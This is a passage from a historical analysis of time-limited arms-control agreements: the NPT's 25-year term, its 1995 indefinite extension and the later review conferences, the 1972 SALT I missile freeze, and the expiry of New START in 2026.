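The treaty also provides for a review conference in Geneva five years after entry into force, and for more at five-year intervals if a majority of the parties ask for them. The Americans had suggested a review in their first draft. The Soviet negotiators thought it unnecessary and feared it might weaken the treaty's basic obligations, but they accepted it in exchange for a concession on the rules for amendments. In early 1968 Sweden proposed repeating the reviews, and Britain, with Italian support, widened them to cover the aims in the preamble, which include ending nuclear tests and eliminating nuclear arsenals.

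The *NPT Briefing Book* treats the reviews and the 25-year conference as parts of one compromise with Italy and West Germany, although the August 1967 drafts already contained the first review. The reviews let governments complain regularly about slow disarmament or weak security, but did not let them change the treaty's terms or release any country from them.

Withdrawal is the only one of these procedures that a state can use alone. It is also quick, so a state facing a sudden threat does not have to wait for a conference. But the state must cite events related to the subject of the treaty, and it must notify the UN Security Council as well as the other parties. Brazil and Romania objected unsuccessfully to notifying the Council. An ally worried by gradual change would have had to wait for the 25-year vote and hope that most other parties felt the same.

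### How far the term won signatures

Dozens of countries signed the treaty on 1 July 1968, but Italy did not sign until January 1969, West Germany until that November and Japan until February 1970. Italy and West Germany ratified it in May 1975, and Japan in June 1976.

The superpowers had good reason to pursue these signatures. Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko told his country's legislature that the treaty would have meaning only if West Germany and similarly developed states took part. The Americans feared that their allies would stay out if the text ignored their concerns. They therefore offered much else besides the 25-year term, so the term's effect is hard to isolate.

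In April 1967, for instance, the United States stated in writing that the treaty would not stop it from keeping nuclear weapons on allied soil, or stop NATO members from planning their use. It also said that a future federated Europe could inherit the weapons of a member state. The Americans told Italy it could delay ratification until the neighbours that most concerned it had ratified. They and the British offered to open their own civil nuclear plants to IAEA inspection, which partly answered the German and Japanese complaint that inspectors might steal industrial secrets.

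Inspections caused at least as much difficulty as the treaty's duration. Italy and West Germany belonged to the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which already had its own inspectors. In September 1967 both countries' ambassadors to NATO criticised a Soviet compromise that did not clearly recognise Euratom's role (U.S. Department of State, 2018). The final text let Euratom's members negotiate jointly with the IAEA, which led to an agreement in 1973. Italy and West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975. The 25-year term had been in the text since January 1968, so it cannot explain the timing of their ratification.

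The best evidence that the treaty's duration mattered comes from West Germany. Von Lilienfeld called duration the key point. Diplomats have reason to exaggerate, but he said this privately and ranked duration above seven other complaints. The superpowers' offer did not end West German objections. *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified American records, shows that Chancellor Kiesinger had wanted a much shorter term and still thought the treaty too inflexible. In April 1968 a senior official said that West Germany would not be among the first to sign. The finance minister, Franz-Josef Strauss, whose party was a major part of the governing coalition, strongly opposed the treaty.

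The 25-year limit had not persuaded Kiesinger's government to sign the treaty. West Germany signed only after the 1969 election had made Brandt chancellor, and he accepted the same term. In Australia, Prime Minister John Gorton objected in 1968 to giving up the nuclear option "for a period as long as twenty-five years". Australia signed in 1970 but ratified only in 1973, after the Labor Party had come to power. In both countries a change of government seems to have mattered more than the length of the term. Still, Brandt had asked for five-year renewals in 1967, so he might have found a permanent treaty much harder to sign.

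The case is weaker for Italy and Japan. Italy campaigned longest for a limit, but its foreign ministry was shocked when the superpowers presented their January 1968 draft, and was still unhappy about Italy's status later that year. Japan had questioned unlimited duration in early 1967, but its later public criticism was mainly about disarmament. In 1968 it told the UN that the treaty would lack a moral basis unless the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament.

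Italy, West Germany and Japan never had to choose between this treaty and an identical one without an end date. The 25-year term probably removed a serious objection in West Germany and Italy, but it would not have been enough without the concessions on inspections, civil technology and NATO. Joining late also shortened the commitment, because the 25 years ran from the treaty's entry into force on 5 March 1970, whenever a state joined. Italy and West Germany were therefore committed for just under 20 years before the vote on extending it, and Japan for less than 19.

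## How the treaty was made permanent in 1995, and what the permanence cost

The conference to decide how long the treaty would last opened in New York on 17 April 1995. The treaty had 178 parties by then, so a decision needed 90 votes. China and France had joined in 1992, and all five nuclear-weapon states took part for the first time.

In the 1960s, the pressure for a time limit came mainly from industrial allies of the United States. By 1995, two of them, Germany and Japan, were on a small committee collecting signatures for a permanent treaty. Most of the demand for another time limit now came from developing countries in the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of states that had stayed out of the Cold War alliances.

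### The proposals for extension

The parties could extend the treaty indefinitely, for one more fixed period, or for a series of periods. The United States, its allies and Russia wanted to extend it indefinitely and without conditions. Rauf and Johnson (1995), in *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, report that Nigeria at first preferred a single short extension, but that nobody formally proposed one.

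The main alternative was a "rolling" extension. Indonesia and ten other non-aligned states proposed extending the treaty for 25 years at a time, with each new period starting automatically unless a majority of the parties decided otherwise. The first decision would have come in 2020. Based on the 1995 membership, 90 states would have had to vote to end the treaty, while a deadlock or boycott would have kept it going. Malaysia, one of the sponsors, said this would "in effect" have been an indefinite extension, but wanted the recurring date because it would give the parties a legal basis for judging whether the nuclear-weapon states had disarmed.

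Mexico proposed extending the treaty indefinitely, together with a list of disarmament measures that included a ban on nuclear tests and an end to the production of nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) records the support for each proposal.

| Proposed by | Duration | Sponsors on 5 May | Sponsors by 11 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Indefinite, with nothing attached | 103 | 111 |
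| Indonesia and like-minded states | 25-year periods, renewing unless a majority objects | 11 | 14 |
| Mexico | Indefinite, with disarmament measures attached | 1 | 1 |

Canada spent months gathering signatures for indefinite extension. In January 1995 the Canadians judged that it was the leading option but still lacked a majority. They drew up a list of 74 governments to lobby, of which 28 were undecided, 19 leaned against and 27 leaned in favour. They had 65 signatures by 1 May and reached 90 on 4 May. Rauf, who served on the Canadian delegation, and Johnson explain that Australia, Sweden and several others supported permanence but signed late because they feared that an early majority would remove any reason for the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate about disarmament.

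The opponents never agreed on an alternative. Non-aligned ministers met at Bandung in Indonesia from 25 to 27 April, during the second week of the New York conference, and left without a common position. Rauf and Johnson think the rolling extension might have attracted wider support if the movement's leaders had proposed it months earlier.

### Whether the treaty could have lapsed

The parties still disagreed about whether the treaty would lapse if no option won a majority. Graham had argued that it would continue, while India and Nigeria had spoken as if it would expire. In 1968 the American delegate had told negotiators in Geneva that the conference would meet "to decide how much longer the treaty should continue". This suggests that some extension was certain but that somebody had to grant it. Diplomats still spoke of expiry in 1995. Algeria's delegate told the conference that his country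 had joined a few months earlier, when the treaty's validity "was nearing expiration".

Before the conference, Iran asked what would happen if no proposal won a majority. Indonesia suggested voting on all the proposals at once. If none received the 90 votes needed for a majority, the parties would drop the least popular and vote again. The parties broadly accepted this procedure, which made a deadlock less likely but still possible, because an option needed 90 votes however many states abstained. No court or conference has ever answered Iran's question, which no longer mattered in practice once Canada had collected 90 signatures for its proposal.

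Supporters of permanence also used doubt about the treaty's survival, though in principle that doubt should have helped the states that wanted something in return for their votes. Western diplomats presented the other options as full of legal pitfalls, and Canada made a point of explaining to undecided governments what a threat to end the treaty would mean for their security.

Graham's other legal argument was at least as useful to the nuclear-weapon states. Graham, who by 1995 was a senior member of the American delegation, held that the conference could choose a duration but could not attach new conditions to it, because a condition would amount to an amendment, which any nuclear-weapon state could veto. If he was right, a majority could choose a shorter duration for the treaty but could not make its continuation depend on disarmament.

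### South Africa's proposal and the president's group

South Africa had built nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. On 19 April 1995 its foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, announced that it would support indefinite extension. He also proposed stronger reviews and a set of principles on disarmament and non-proliferation to serve as a "yardstick" for the treaty's performance.

*Extending the NPT?*, edited by Onderco and Nuti (2020), records a 2018 meeting at which former negotiators compared their memories of the conference. They recalled a "Mandela effect", in which other non-aligned governments disliked South Africa's position but found it very hard to contradict Nelson Mandela's government. They disagreed about where the principles had come from. Sven Jurschewsky, a Canadian, traced them to a conversation with a South African diplomat at a pool table in an English manor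 house, and said the two of them had written a joint draft. Abdul Minty, who had led the discussion inside the South African government, replied that its diplomats had no authority to enter into such talks. Even if Jurschewsky is right, the proposal probably owed much of its effect to coming from South Africa, since Canada was openly campaigning for the other side.

The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, based a compromise on the proposal. He invited 25 delegations, including the nuclear-weapon states and their main critics, to negotiate in private from the second week. According to the 2018 record, he personally favoured a 25-year rolling extension. *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (Dhanapala and Rydell, 2005) explains that many states feared losing their leverage over the nuclear powers if the treaty became permanent, and that Dhanapala thought stronger reviews could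 preserve or even increase that leverage.

### What the parties agreed on 11 May

The parties adopted three decisions and a resolution. The first decision strengthened the reviews, which would continue every five years. The NPT Review Conference's *Decisions and resolution adopted by the Conference* (1995) provided for a preparatory meeting of ten working days in each of the three years before a review. Earlier preparatory meetings had dealt mainly with procedure, but at these the parties were to discuss how well they were carrying out the treaty and make recommendations. At each review, they were to assess past results and identify where they should make further progress.

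Decision 2 contained the principles. Its programme for disarmament had three parts:

- The parties would complete negotiations on a treaty banning all nuclear tests no later than 1996.
- They would immediately begin negotiating a ban on producing fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb) for weapons, and conclude it early.
- The nuclear-weapon states would make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons, with the "ultimate goal" of eliminating them.

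Only the test ban had a date, which Mexico had insisted on and the other delegations got by putting heavy pressure on France. Mexico also wanted the nuclear-weapon states to stop testing until the ban took effect, but France and China reduced this to a promise of "utmost restraint". *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), an early assessment by the disarmament research group ACRONYM, points out that an "ultimate goal" can be either the most important goal or merely the last one. The nuclear-weapon states would probably have rejected the sentence if the phrase had been unambiguous.

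The parties extended the treaty indefinitely in Decision 3, whose preamble mentioned the other two decisions. Indonesia's foreign minister, Ali Alatas, had pressed this idea on Dhanapala on 5 May. Iran therefore called the result a "conditional indefinite extension". Rauf and Johnson reject that description, because breaking a promise made in the first two decisions would not undo the extension. The extension was legally binding, while the other decisions were only politically binding. This distinction mattered so much to the nuclear-weapon states that the final text listed the three decisions on separate lines, so that nobody could read the extension as depending on the others.

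Egypt was responsible for the fourth part of the package. In 1994 it had told the United States that it would not support a long extension unless Israel, which had never joined the treaty, took a concrete step towards membership. Israel took no such step. The Egyptians realised they could not stop the extension, but they could demand a vote on it, which almost everyone else now wanted to avoid. On 9 May, 14 Arab states introduced a resolution criticising Israel by name, and the United States refused to accept it. After negotiations involving President Clinton, the parties agreed on a text that called on all states in the region to join the treaty and supported a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. The Arab states would not sponsor a text that did not name Israel, so the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored it.

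### Why there was no vote

Dhanapala believed that a divided vote would show weak confidence in the treaty. He also had practical reasons to avoid a vote. The non-aligned states wanted a secret ballot to protect smaller countries from pressure, while the Western states and Russia wanted an open one, and the parties had not settled the question when the conference ended.

According to the negotiators who met in 2018, the White House put pressure on Mexico and Venezuela by contacting their leaders about their ambassadors, who had both been promoting alternatives to permanent extension. Mexico's ambassador became noticeably quiet, and Venezuela's left the conference.

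Dhanapala solved the problem with wording. His first draft said that the conference decided "by consensus" that a majority existed for indefinite extension. Some states objected even to that, so he removed "by consensus". The final text said only that, "as a majority exists", the treaty would continue indefinitely. A government that opposed permanence could accept this as a statement about what other governments wanted. Last-minute objections from Iran delayed the meeting on 11 May by about two hours. Dhanapala then asked whether anyone objected to the three decisions and brought down his gavel.

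Malaysia then said that there had been no consensus and that a secret ballot would have produced a different outcome. Nigeria agreed, saying that several states privately preferred rolling periods. They may have been right about some governments, but 111 states had publicly sponsored the Canadian text. Even if no other state voted for it, at least 22 sponsors would have had to abandon it to bring its support below 90. Dhanapala thought that many of the sponsors found Mexico's version attractive. But Mexico also proposed indefinite duration, so a secret ballot was more likely to have changed the promises attached to the extension than its length.

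The conference failed at its other task, reviewing the previous five years. Talks on a final declaration collapsed on 12 May, mainly over disarmament. Some non-aligned states felt they had already conceded too much, and some Western delegations, having won the extension, saw little need to compromise.

### What became of the promises

| Promise of 1995 | Record since |
|---|---|
| Complete a test-ban treaty by 1996 | Opened for signature in September 1996, but never in force |
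| Use "utmost restraint" in testing until it takes effect | China tested within days and France within months; both announced an end to testing in 1996 |
| Begin and soon conclude talks on fissile material | No treaty, and no sustained negotiations |
| Reduce nuclear weapons, with elimination as the ultimate goal | Large American and Russian cuts, but no timetable for elimination |
| Supply nuclear material only to states that accept full inspections | Many suppliers disregarded this for India after 2005 |
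| Work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | No such zone; Israel remains outside the treaty |

Negotiators met the only deadline, which required them to complete the test-ban treaty but not to bring it into force. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. India has never signed it, the US Senate rejected it in 1999, China has not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The promise still had some practical effect, since regular testing by the five nuclear-weapon states ended in 1996.

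The fissile-material treaty had no deadline, and it was to be negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which acts only by consensus and includes India and Pakistan, two states outside the NPT. The negotiators of 1995 left open whether the treaty would cover existing stocks. Pakistan has blocked negotiations since 2009, objecting that a ban on future production alone would lock in India's larger stock of material. Such a ban would be a freeze, and trailing states usually raise this objection when asked to accept a freeze with no end date.

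The rule on nuclear supplies restricted both sellers and buyers of civil technology, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which had refused to join the NPT. Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, note that many suppliers ignored the rule after the United States decided in 2005 to expand nuclear cooperation with India. India gained one of the main civil benefits of membership without giving up its weapons. This was a worse precedent than a missed deadline for any non-nuclear-weapon state that had accepted permanent restrictions partly to obtain that technology.

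The Middle East resolution had one result: the last Arab states outside the treaty, Djibouti, Oman and the United Arab Emirates, had all joined by early 1997. This left Israel as the only state in the region outside the treaty, which sharpened the Arab grievance.

### The reviews after 1995

At first the stronger reviews seemed to work. In 2000 the parties agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament, including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals, which was much firmer than the 1995 wording. In 2010 they agreed on 22 disarmament actions. They also agreed to hold a conference in 2012 about the Middle East zone, but it never took place.

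The other four reviews ended without an agreed outcome:

- In 2005 the parties spent much of the conference disputing the agenda, largely because the United States resisted being held to the disarmament commitments of 1995 and 2000.
- In 2015 the United States blocked the final document over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone.
- In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.
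- In May 2026 the United States and Iran could not agree on what the document should say about Iran.

Accounts differ on why the 2026 review conference failed. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the final draft said Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the association that the American delegation insisted on keeping a passage about Iran. Iran rejected the passage and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called this "a very important reason" for the impasse, but said that other sections had also caused difficulties. He denied that any state had blocked the document, explaining that he saw there was no consensus and never put it forward.

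Goodman (2026) argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the conference deadlocked over a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022, and concludes that reviews should not focus on such issues. Khotcholava (2026) describes wider divisions in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, spanning disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. Iran was clearly the immediate obstacle, but Viet never presented the text for adoption, so nobody can know whether another delegation would have objected if the passage on Iran had been resolved.

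The Arab states would find Goodman's advice hard to accept, because they agreed to make the treaty permanent partly in return for a commitment on the Middle East. Dhanapala doubts that the parties would have extended the treaty without a vote if they had not settled the Middle East issue.

### Did the non-nuclear-weapon states give away their lever?

Malaysia told the conference that indefinite extension gave the nuclear-weapon states "carte blanche". Nigeria predicted that it would remove the urge to negotiate on disarmament, discourage other countries from joining and put off the elimination of nuclear weapons far into the future. Both countries believed that the approaching deadline had given the other parties leverage over the nuclear-weapon states that they would never have again.

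There is good evidence that the date produced concessions. In late 1994 American officials concluded that they would have to offer something to win the extension. In the months before the conference, the United States stopped insisting on a right to leave the test-ban treaty after ten years, the kind of early exit it was asking others to give up. Britain and France dropped their demand to allow tests in exceptional circumstances. On 11 April, six days before the conference opened, the Security Council adopted a resolution on the security of non-nuclear-weapon states. Governments also had other reasons for these steps, but the timing of the steps is hard to explain without the conference.

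The non-nuclear-weapon states had less leverage than this suggests, because letting the treaty lapse would have hurt them. They would have lost their neighbours' promises not to build nuclear weapons, while the nuclear-weapon states would have kept their arsenals. If Egypt had let the treaty end in protest at Israel's arsenal, it would have freed Iraq and Iran from their obligations without placing any on Israel. Inspectors had uncovered a secret Iraqi weapons programme only a few years earlier. Rauf and Johnson conclude that most states decided for themselves that their security required an indefinite treaty or something close to it, and that the great powers underestimated how many had done so.

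The critics' speeches show how weak the threat was. Malaysia said that anything other than rolling periods meant abandoning a historic moment, then said it remained committed to the treaty. Nigeria promised to keep cooperating fully. Neither government hinted that it might leave, and a nuclear-weapon state could reasonably conclude that they would not have let the treaty collapse either.

The critics could answer that they never needed to threaten collapse, because a majority could have extended the treaty for five or ten years and demanded progress before extending it again. That threat would have been much more believable, since the treaty would have stayed in force. But a series of short extensions would have revived the danger American officials described in 1967, that governments would prepare for each approaching exit date. Short extensions also had almost no support. The only alternative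 with a group behind it was the rolling proposal, which had 14 sponsors and would have let the parties end the treaty only once every 25 years, with 90 votes.

Nigeria's predictions have had mixed results. Brazil joined the treaty in 1998 and Cuba in 2002, so permanence did not stop it from growing. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, but the negotiators who met in 2018 thought that domestic nationalism explained this better than the extension did. As for disarmament, by Malaysia's own figures the United States and Russia had 40,000 warheads in 1995, compared with 38,700 in 1970, so the 25-year fixed term had not brought their arsenals below the 1970 level. The world total has since fallen to roughly 12,000 under the permanent treaty. The end of the Cold War accounts for most of that fall, and it would be wrong to credit permanence for it or to blame the fixed term for the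 earlier build-up.

The clearest loss was the power the parties had in 1995 to decide the treaty's future by majority, with no veto for the nuclear-weapon states. The reviews that were supposed to replace this power work by consensus, so any party can block an agreed outcome, as the United States did in 2015 and Russia did in 2022. A failed review also has little effect on the nuclear-weapon states, because the treaty continues regardless. A dissatisfied party can only withdraw, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003, or apply pressure from outside the treaty. In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no state that has such weapons has joined it.

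The non-nuclear-weapon states probably had to give up their leverage at some point, since so few of them were willing to use it, but they may have received too little in return. According to the 2018 record, the United States had been prepared to consider a legally binding promise not to use nuclear weapons against them, which they had sought for decades, but it never had to offer one.

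## The five-year missile freeze of 1972 and the end of New START in 2026

On 26 May 1972, two years after the NPT came into force, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. Together they are known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted missile defences and had no end date. The Interim Agreement froze long-range missile launchers for five years, and its preamble cited the two governments' duty under Article VI of the NPT to negotiate on their own arsenals.

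### What the Interim Agreement froze

The agreement limited launchers (silos on land and launch tubes on submarines) but not warheads. Neither side could start building silos for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, though each could finish those already under construction. The text, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), gives no totals for these silos, but the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* puts them at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. A protocol gave the figures for submarines.

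| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Silos for intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes, finished or under construction | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Most submarine tubes allowed, if older launchers are retired | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

The higher submarine limits did not raise the totals, because a party had to retire an equal number of older launchers to go above 656 or 740 tubes. If both had used the whole allowance by scrapping old silos, the United States would have had 1,000 silos and 710 tubes, and the Soviet Union 1,408 and 950. The American total would still have been 73 percent of the Soviet one, slightly above the 70 percent that the Japanese navy sought but did not get in 1922.

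Each side monitored the other with its own satellites and other intelligence, and promised not to hide its launchers. Launchers were the practical thing to limit because silos could be counted from satellites, while the number of warheads on a missile could not.

The agreement would last five years unless the parties replaced it sooner, and either could withdraw on six months' notice by citing a threat to its supreme interests. Like the 1930 naval treaty, it stated that its terms would not prejudice those of a later agreement. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, declared on 9 May that if the two sides did not reach a fuller agreement within five years, the United States might have grounds to withdraw from the ABM Treaty. The Soviet Union therefore risked losing the limits on American missile defences if it let the talks stall.

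### Why Washington accepted fewer launchers

In 1972 the Soviet Union was still adding launchers and the United States was not. According to a contemporary analysis reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), the agreement's supporters compared the agreed levels with what the Soviet Union would probably have had after five more years without an agreement, and ignored what it had when the talks began. By that comparison, the freeze stopped the Soviet buildup while the United States gave up little. This matches the first case in the example of ten units against six, in which the trailing state gains from any halt.

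The United States was behind only in the launchers that the agreement counted. It had roughly three times as many long-range bombers, which the agreement left out. It also had a head start in multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. According to *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia entry, the talks opened a year late, in the autumn of 1969, and during the delay the United States successfully tested MIRVs, five years before the Soviet Union did. The negotiators then placed no limits on MIRVs.

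The Soviet government disputed that it had received the better terms. Its negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, pointed out that America's NATO allies also had missile submarines. By his count, the alliance could have 50 submarines with 800 launch tubes. He said that the higher Soviet ceiling "only partially compensates" for the imbalance, which he blamed partly on American submarine bases abroad. He also claimed a Soviet right to build more submarines if the allies did. Smith rejected the argument on 24 May and again on the day of the signing. Each government could therefore tell critics at home that the other side had the advantage and that the next agreement would correct this.

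American military leaders wanted something more immediate. In *The United States and SALT* (1979), a film transcript from the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, the officer who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1972 recalls being "deeply concerned" about the imbalance. He supported the limit on launchers because Nixon had firmly promised to modernise American strategic forces, which meant spending more on the weapons the agreement did not limit.

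### The Jackson Amendment

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, thought the unequal totals set a dangerous precedent. Congress approved the Interim Agreement on 30 September 1972 with his amendment, which asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit American intercontinental forces to levels below the Soviet Union's. According to *The Aftermath of SALT*, a magazine commentary from the period, the Nixon administration supported the amendment, and Congress committed itself to a vigorous programme of weapons research.

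The amendment was formally a request, but a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, so a president who ignored it would have risked having his treaty rejected. The amendment did not change the five-year freeze, but it made a second unequal agreement very unlikely. The Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* lists equal numbers of missile launchers and bombers for both sides among the main American aims when the next round of talks, SALT II, began.

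The short term made this compromise possible. Senators who disliked the totals could approve them for five years and insist on better ones afterwards. If the agreement had been permanent, they would have had to reject it or accept the inequality. But the five-year limit probably mattered less to Nixon, who had no plans to build more launchers quickly and would have gained from a freeze of almost any length.

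### What each side built during the freeze

Article IV allowed both sides to modernise and replace their missiles. By 1975 the United States had put the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads, into 550 of its silos. Those silos then held 1,650 warheads, rather than the 550 they would have held with single-warhead missiles, and the United States had not dug any new ones. It was also refitting 31 of its 41 missile submarines with Poseidon missiles, which typically carried about ten warheads each. Some of this work had begun before 1972, so the freeze did not cause all of it, but it did nothing to slow it.

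The Soviet Union concentrated on larger missiles. The agreement banned the conversion of silos for "light" missiles into silos for "heavy" ones, but the negotiators could not agree on the boundary between them. On the day of the signing, the Americans stated that they would consider any missile heavy if it was significantly larger in volume than the largest light missile then in service. The Soviet delegation had refused to accept such a definition, so the statement did not bind the Soviet Union. In the mid-1970s the Soviets began replacing their light SS-11 with the SS-19, which could carry about three times the payload and up to six warheads.

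The limit on silo size was also loose. The two sides agreed that silo dimensions could not grow by more than 10 to 15 percent, but did not specify whether this applied to width and depth together. A silo 15 percent larger in every dimension has about 52 percent more volume (1.15³ ≈ 1.52).

The American lead in MIRVs therefore shrank sooner than the agreement's supporters might have hoped, while the Soviet lead in launchers remained. Once Soviet missiles also carried several warheads, the Soviet advantage in launchers and payload worried American planners much more than it had in 1972. Navies in the 1920s had similarly turned to cruisers when the Washington treaty stopped them from building battleships. In both cases the shift was predictable, because the negotiators had knowingly left the alternatives open.

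### October 1977

The Interim Agreement was due to expire on 3 October 1977, and SALT II was still unfinished. On 23 September the United States declared that it would do nothing inconsistent with the agreement while the talks continued, provided the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. The Soviet Union made a matching statement two days later. Neither statement legally extended the agreement, and either government could have changed its mind without giving six months' notice.

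The United States also stayed in the ABM Treaty until 2002, although it had threatened to leave if the five years passed without a fuller agreement.

Both governments still wanted SALT II and could see roughly what it would contain. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev had agreed to limit each side to 2,400 launchers and bombers, of which up to 1,320 could be missile launchers with MIRVs. This satisfied Jackson's demand for equality, at least in numbers. A government that started digging silos in October 1977 would have risked that agreement to build launchers it might soon have to scrap.

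Both sides also gave up little by holding back, because they could still add warheads to their existing launchers, which was a quicker way to increase their forces than building silos. The 1977 statements are good evidence that limits can outlast their expiry date when both parties want a successor agreement, but weaker evidence that governments will hold back when it means giving up something they badly want.

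Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter signed SALT II in June 1979, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December and the Senate never approved the treaty. The two governments still kept broadly to its main limits until 1986, when President Ronald Reagan abandoned them. Together, the 1972 freeze, which Congress had approved for five years, and SALT II restrained the number of launchers for about fourteen years.

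### New START and its only extension

The 2010 New START treaty limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 long-range nuclear warheads deployed on 700 missiles and bombers, and to 800 launchers in all, including those not in use. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that the limit of 800 was meant to stop either side from keeping spare launchers for a rapid expansion. In the example of ten units against six, the equivalent would be a limit on stored parts. But the treaty did not limit stored warheads, and both countries had missiles that could carry more warheads than they did.

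New START's ten-year term began on 5 February 2011. In the last months of 2020, the first Trump administration offered a short extension if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, but Russia refused. President Joe Biden then agreed to extend the treaty by five years, the maximum. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* dates the extension to 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty would have lapsed. The treaty allowed only one extension, so any binding limits after 5 February 2026 would need a new agreement.

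Verification under the treaty had broken down well before then. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the numerical limits. Russia stopped sending data on its forces, and the United States then did the same. American officials later judged that Russia had probably been near the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it slightly at times, though they found no large-scale breach.

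On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for one more year if the United States did the same. President Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Washington never formally replied. The two sides reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement at talks in Abu Dhabi just before the treaty expired. The Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, then said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The objection was odd, because Putin's own offer was informal and two informal statements had been enough in 1977.

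### Why 2026 did not go like 1977

In 1977 both governments wanted a bilateral treaty with equal limits. New START already had equal limits, but in 2026 the United States objected to what they left out. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said on 6 February that Russia's larger stock of short-range nuclear weapons put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". He also wanted limits on new kinds of Russian strategic weapon and on China's growing arsenal. He added that a further extension would not have benefited the United States even if it had been legal (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026).

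China was the hardest of these to settle. Its arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, while the United States and Russia had roughly 4,000 each. A three-way freeze at those levels would hold China to about 15 percent of either rival's arsenal. China refused to join negotiations, saying the two largest powers should cut first, but urged the United States to accept Putin's one-year offer.

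The American argument has some force, because a limit between two countries becomes less useful to them as a third builds up. But it is a better reason for wanting a different successor than for ignoring Putin's offer, since a year of restraint would have bound Russia too and would not have stopped the United States from pressing China. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, warned senators two days before the expiry that if the United States began expanding, Russia could quickly move ahead in loading extra warheads. However, Putin had offered no verification and Russia had already stopped sharing data, so Washington would have had to rely on its own intelligence to check whether Russia kept its promise.

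### What has happened to the limits since

Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would observe the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. The United States has made no matching promise. DiNanno instead pointed out that the country had warheads in storage that it could deploy on the president's order.

By the estimates in *The Aftermath*, both countries could expand substantially without building a single new missile.

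| Forces | Extra American warheads possible | Extra Russian warheads possible |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | About 400, over several years | About 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 400–500 in practice, over many months | 200–300 |
| Bombers | Up to 800, the nearest within days or weeks | Hundreds, fairly quickly |

There are signs that the United States prepared for the treaty's expiry. To comply with New START, the navy had disabled four launch tubes on each of its missile submarines. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million towards reopening them, and clearly timed the work to follow the expiry, since it was for after 1 March 2026, less than four weeks after the treaty's end. But the sum is small for a nuclear programme, and the Federation of American Scientists found that both countries had planned their modernisation on the assumption that neither would exceed the treaty's limits.

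Nobody has yet shown that either side has begun a large build-up. Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at a Moscow institute, expected the United States to enlarge its arsenal but said in July that it had not decided to do so (НСН's *Напоминание триады*). The best public figure for Russia is an outside estimate from March, reproduced in Topwar's *Российский ядерный арсенал в 2026 году* (2026), of 892 warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarines. The total of 1,596 slightly exceeds the treaty limit of 1,550, even before counting bombers. The excess is too small to prove that Russia has broken Lavrov's promise, because the estimate is approximate and Russia no longer publishes the data that could confirm it. According to the same estimate, Russia's modernisation is behind schedule, so some of its restraint may be involuntary.

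Negotiations on a successor have not started. In June, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said that Moscow had noticed American hints about bilateral talks, but that no such dialogue existed (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Рябков*, 2026). By late September, Peskov was saying that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

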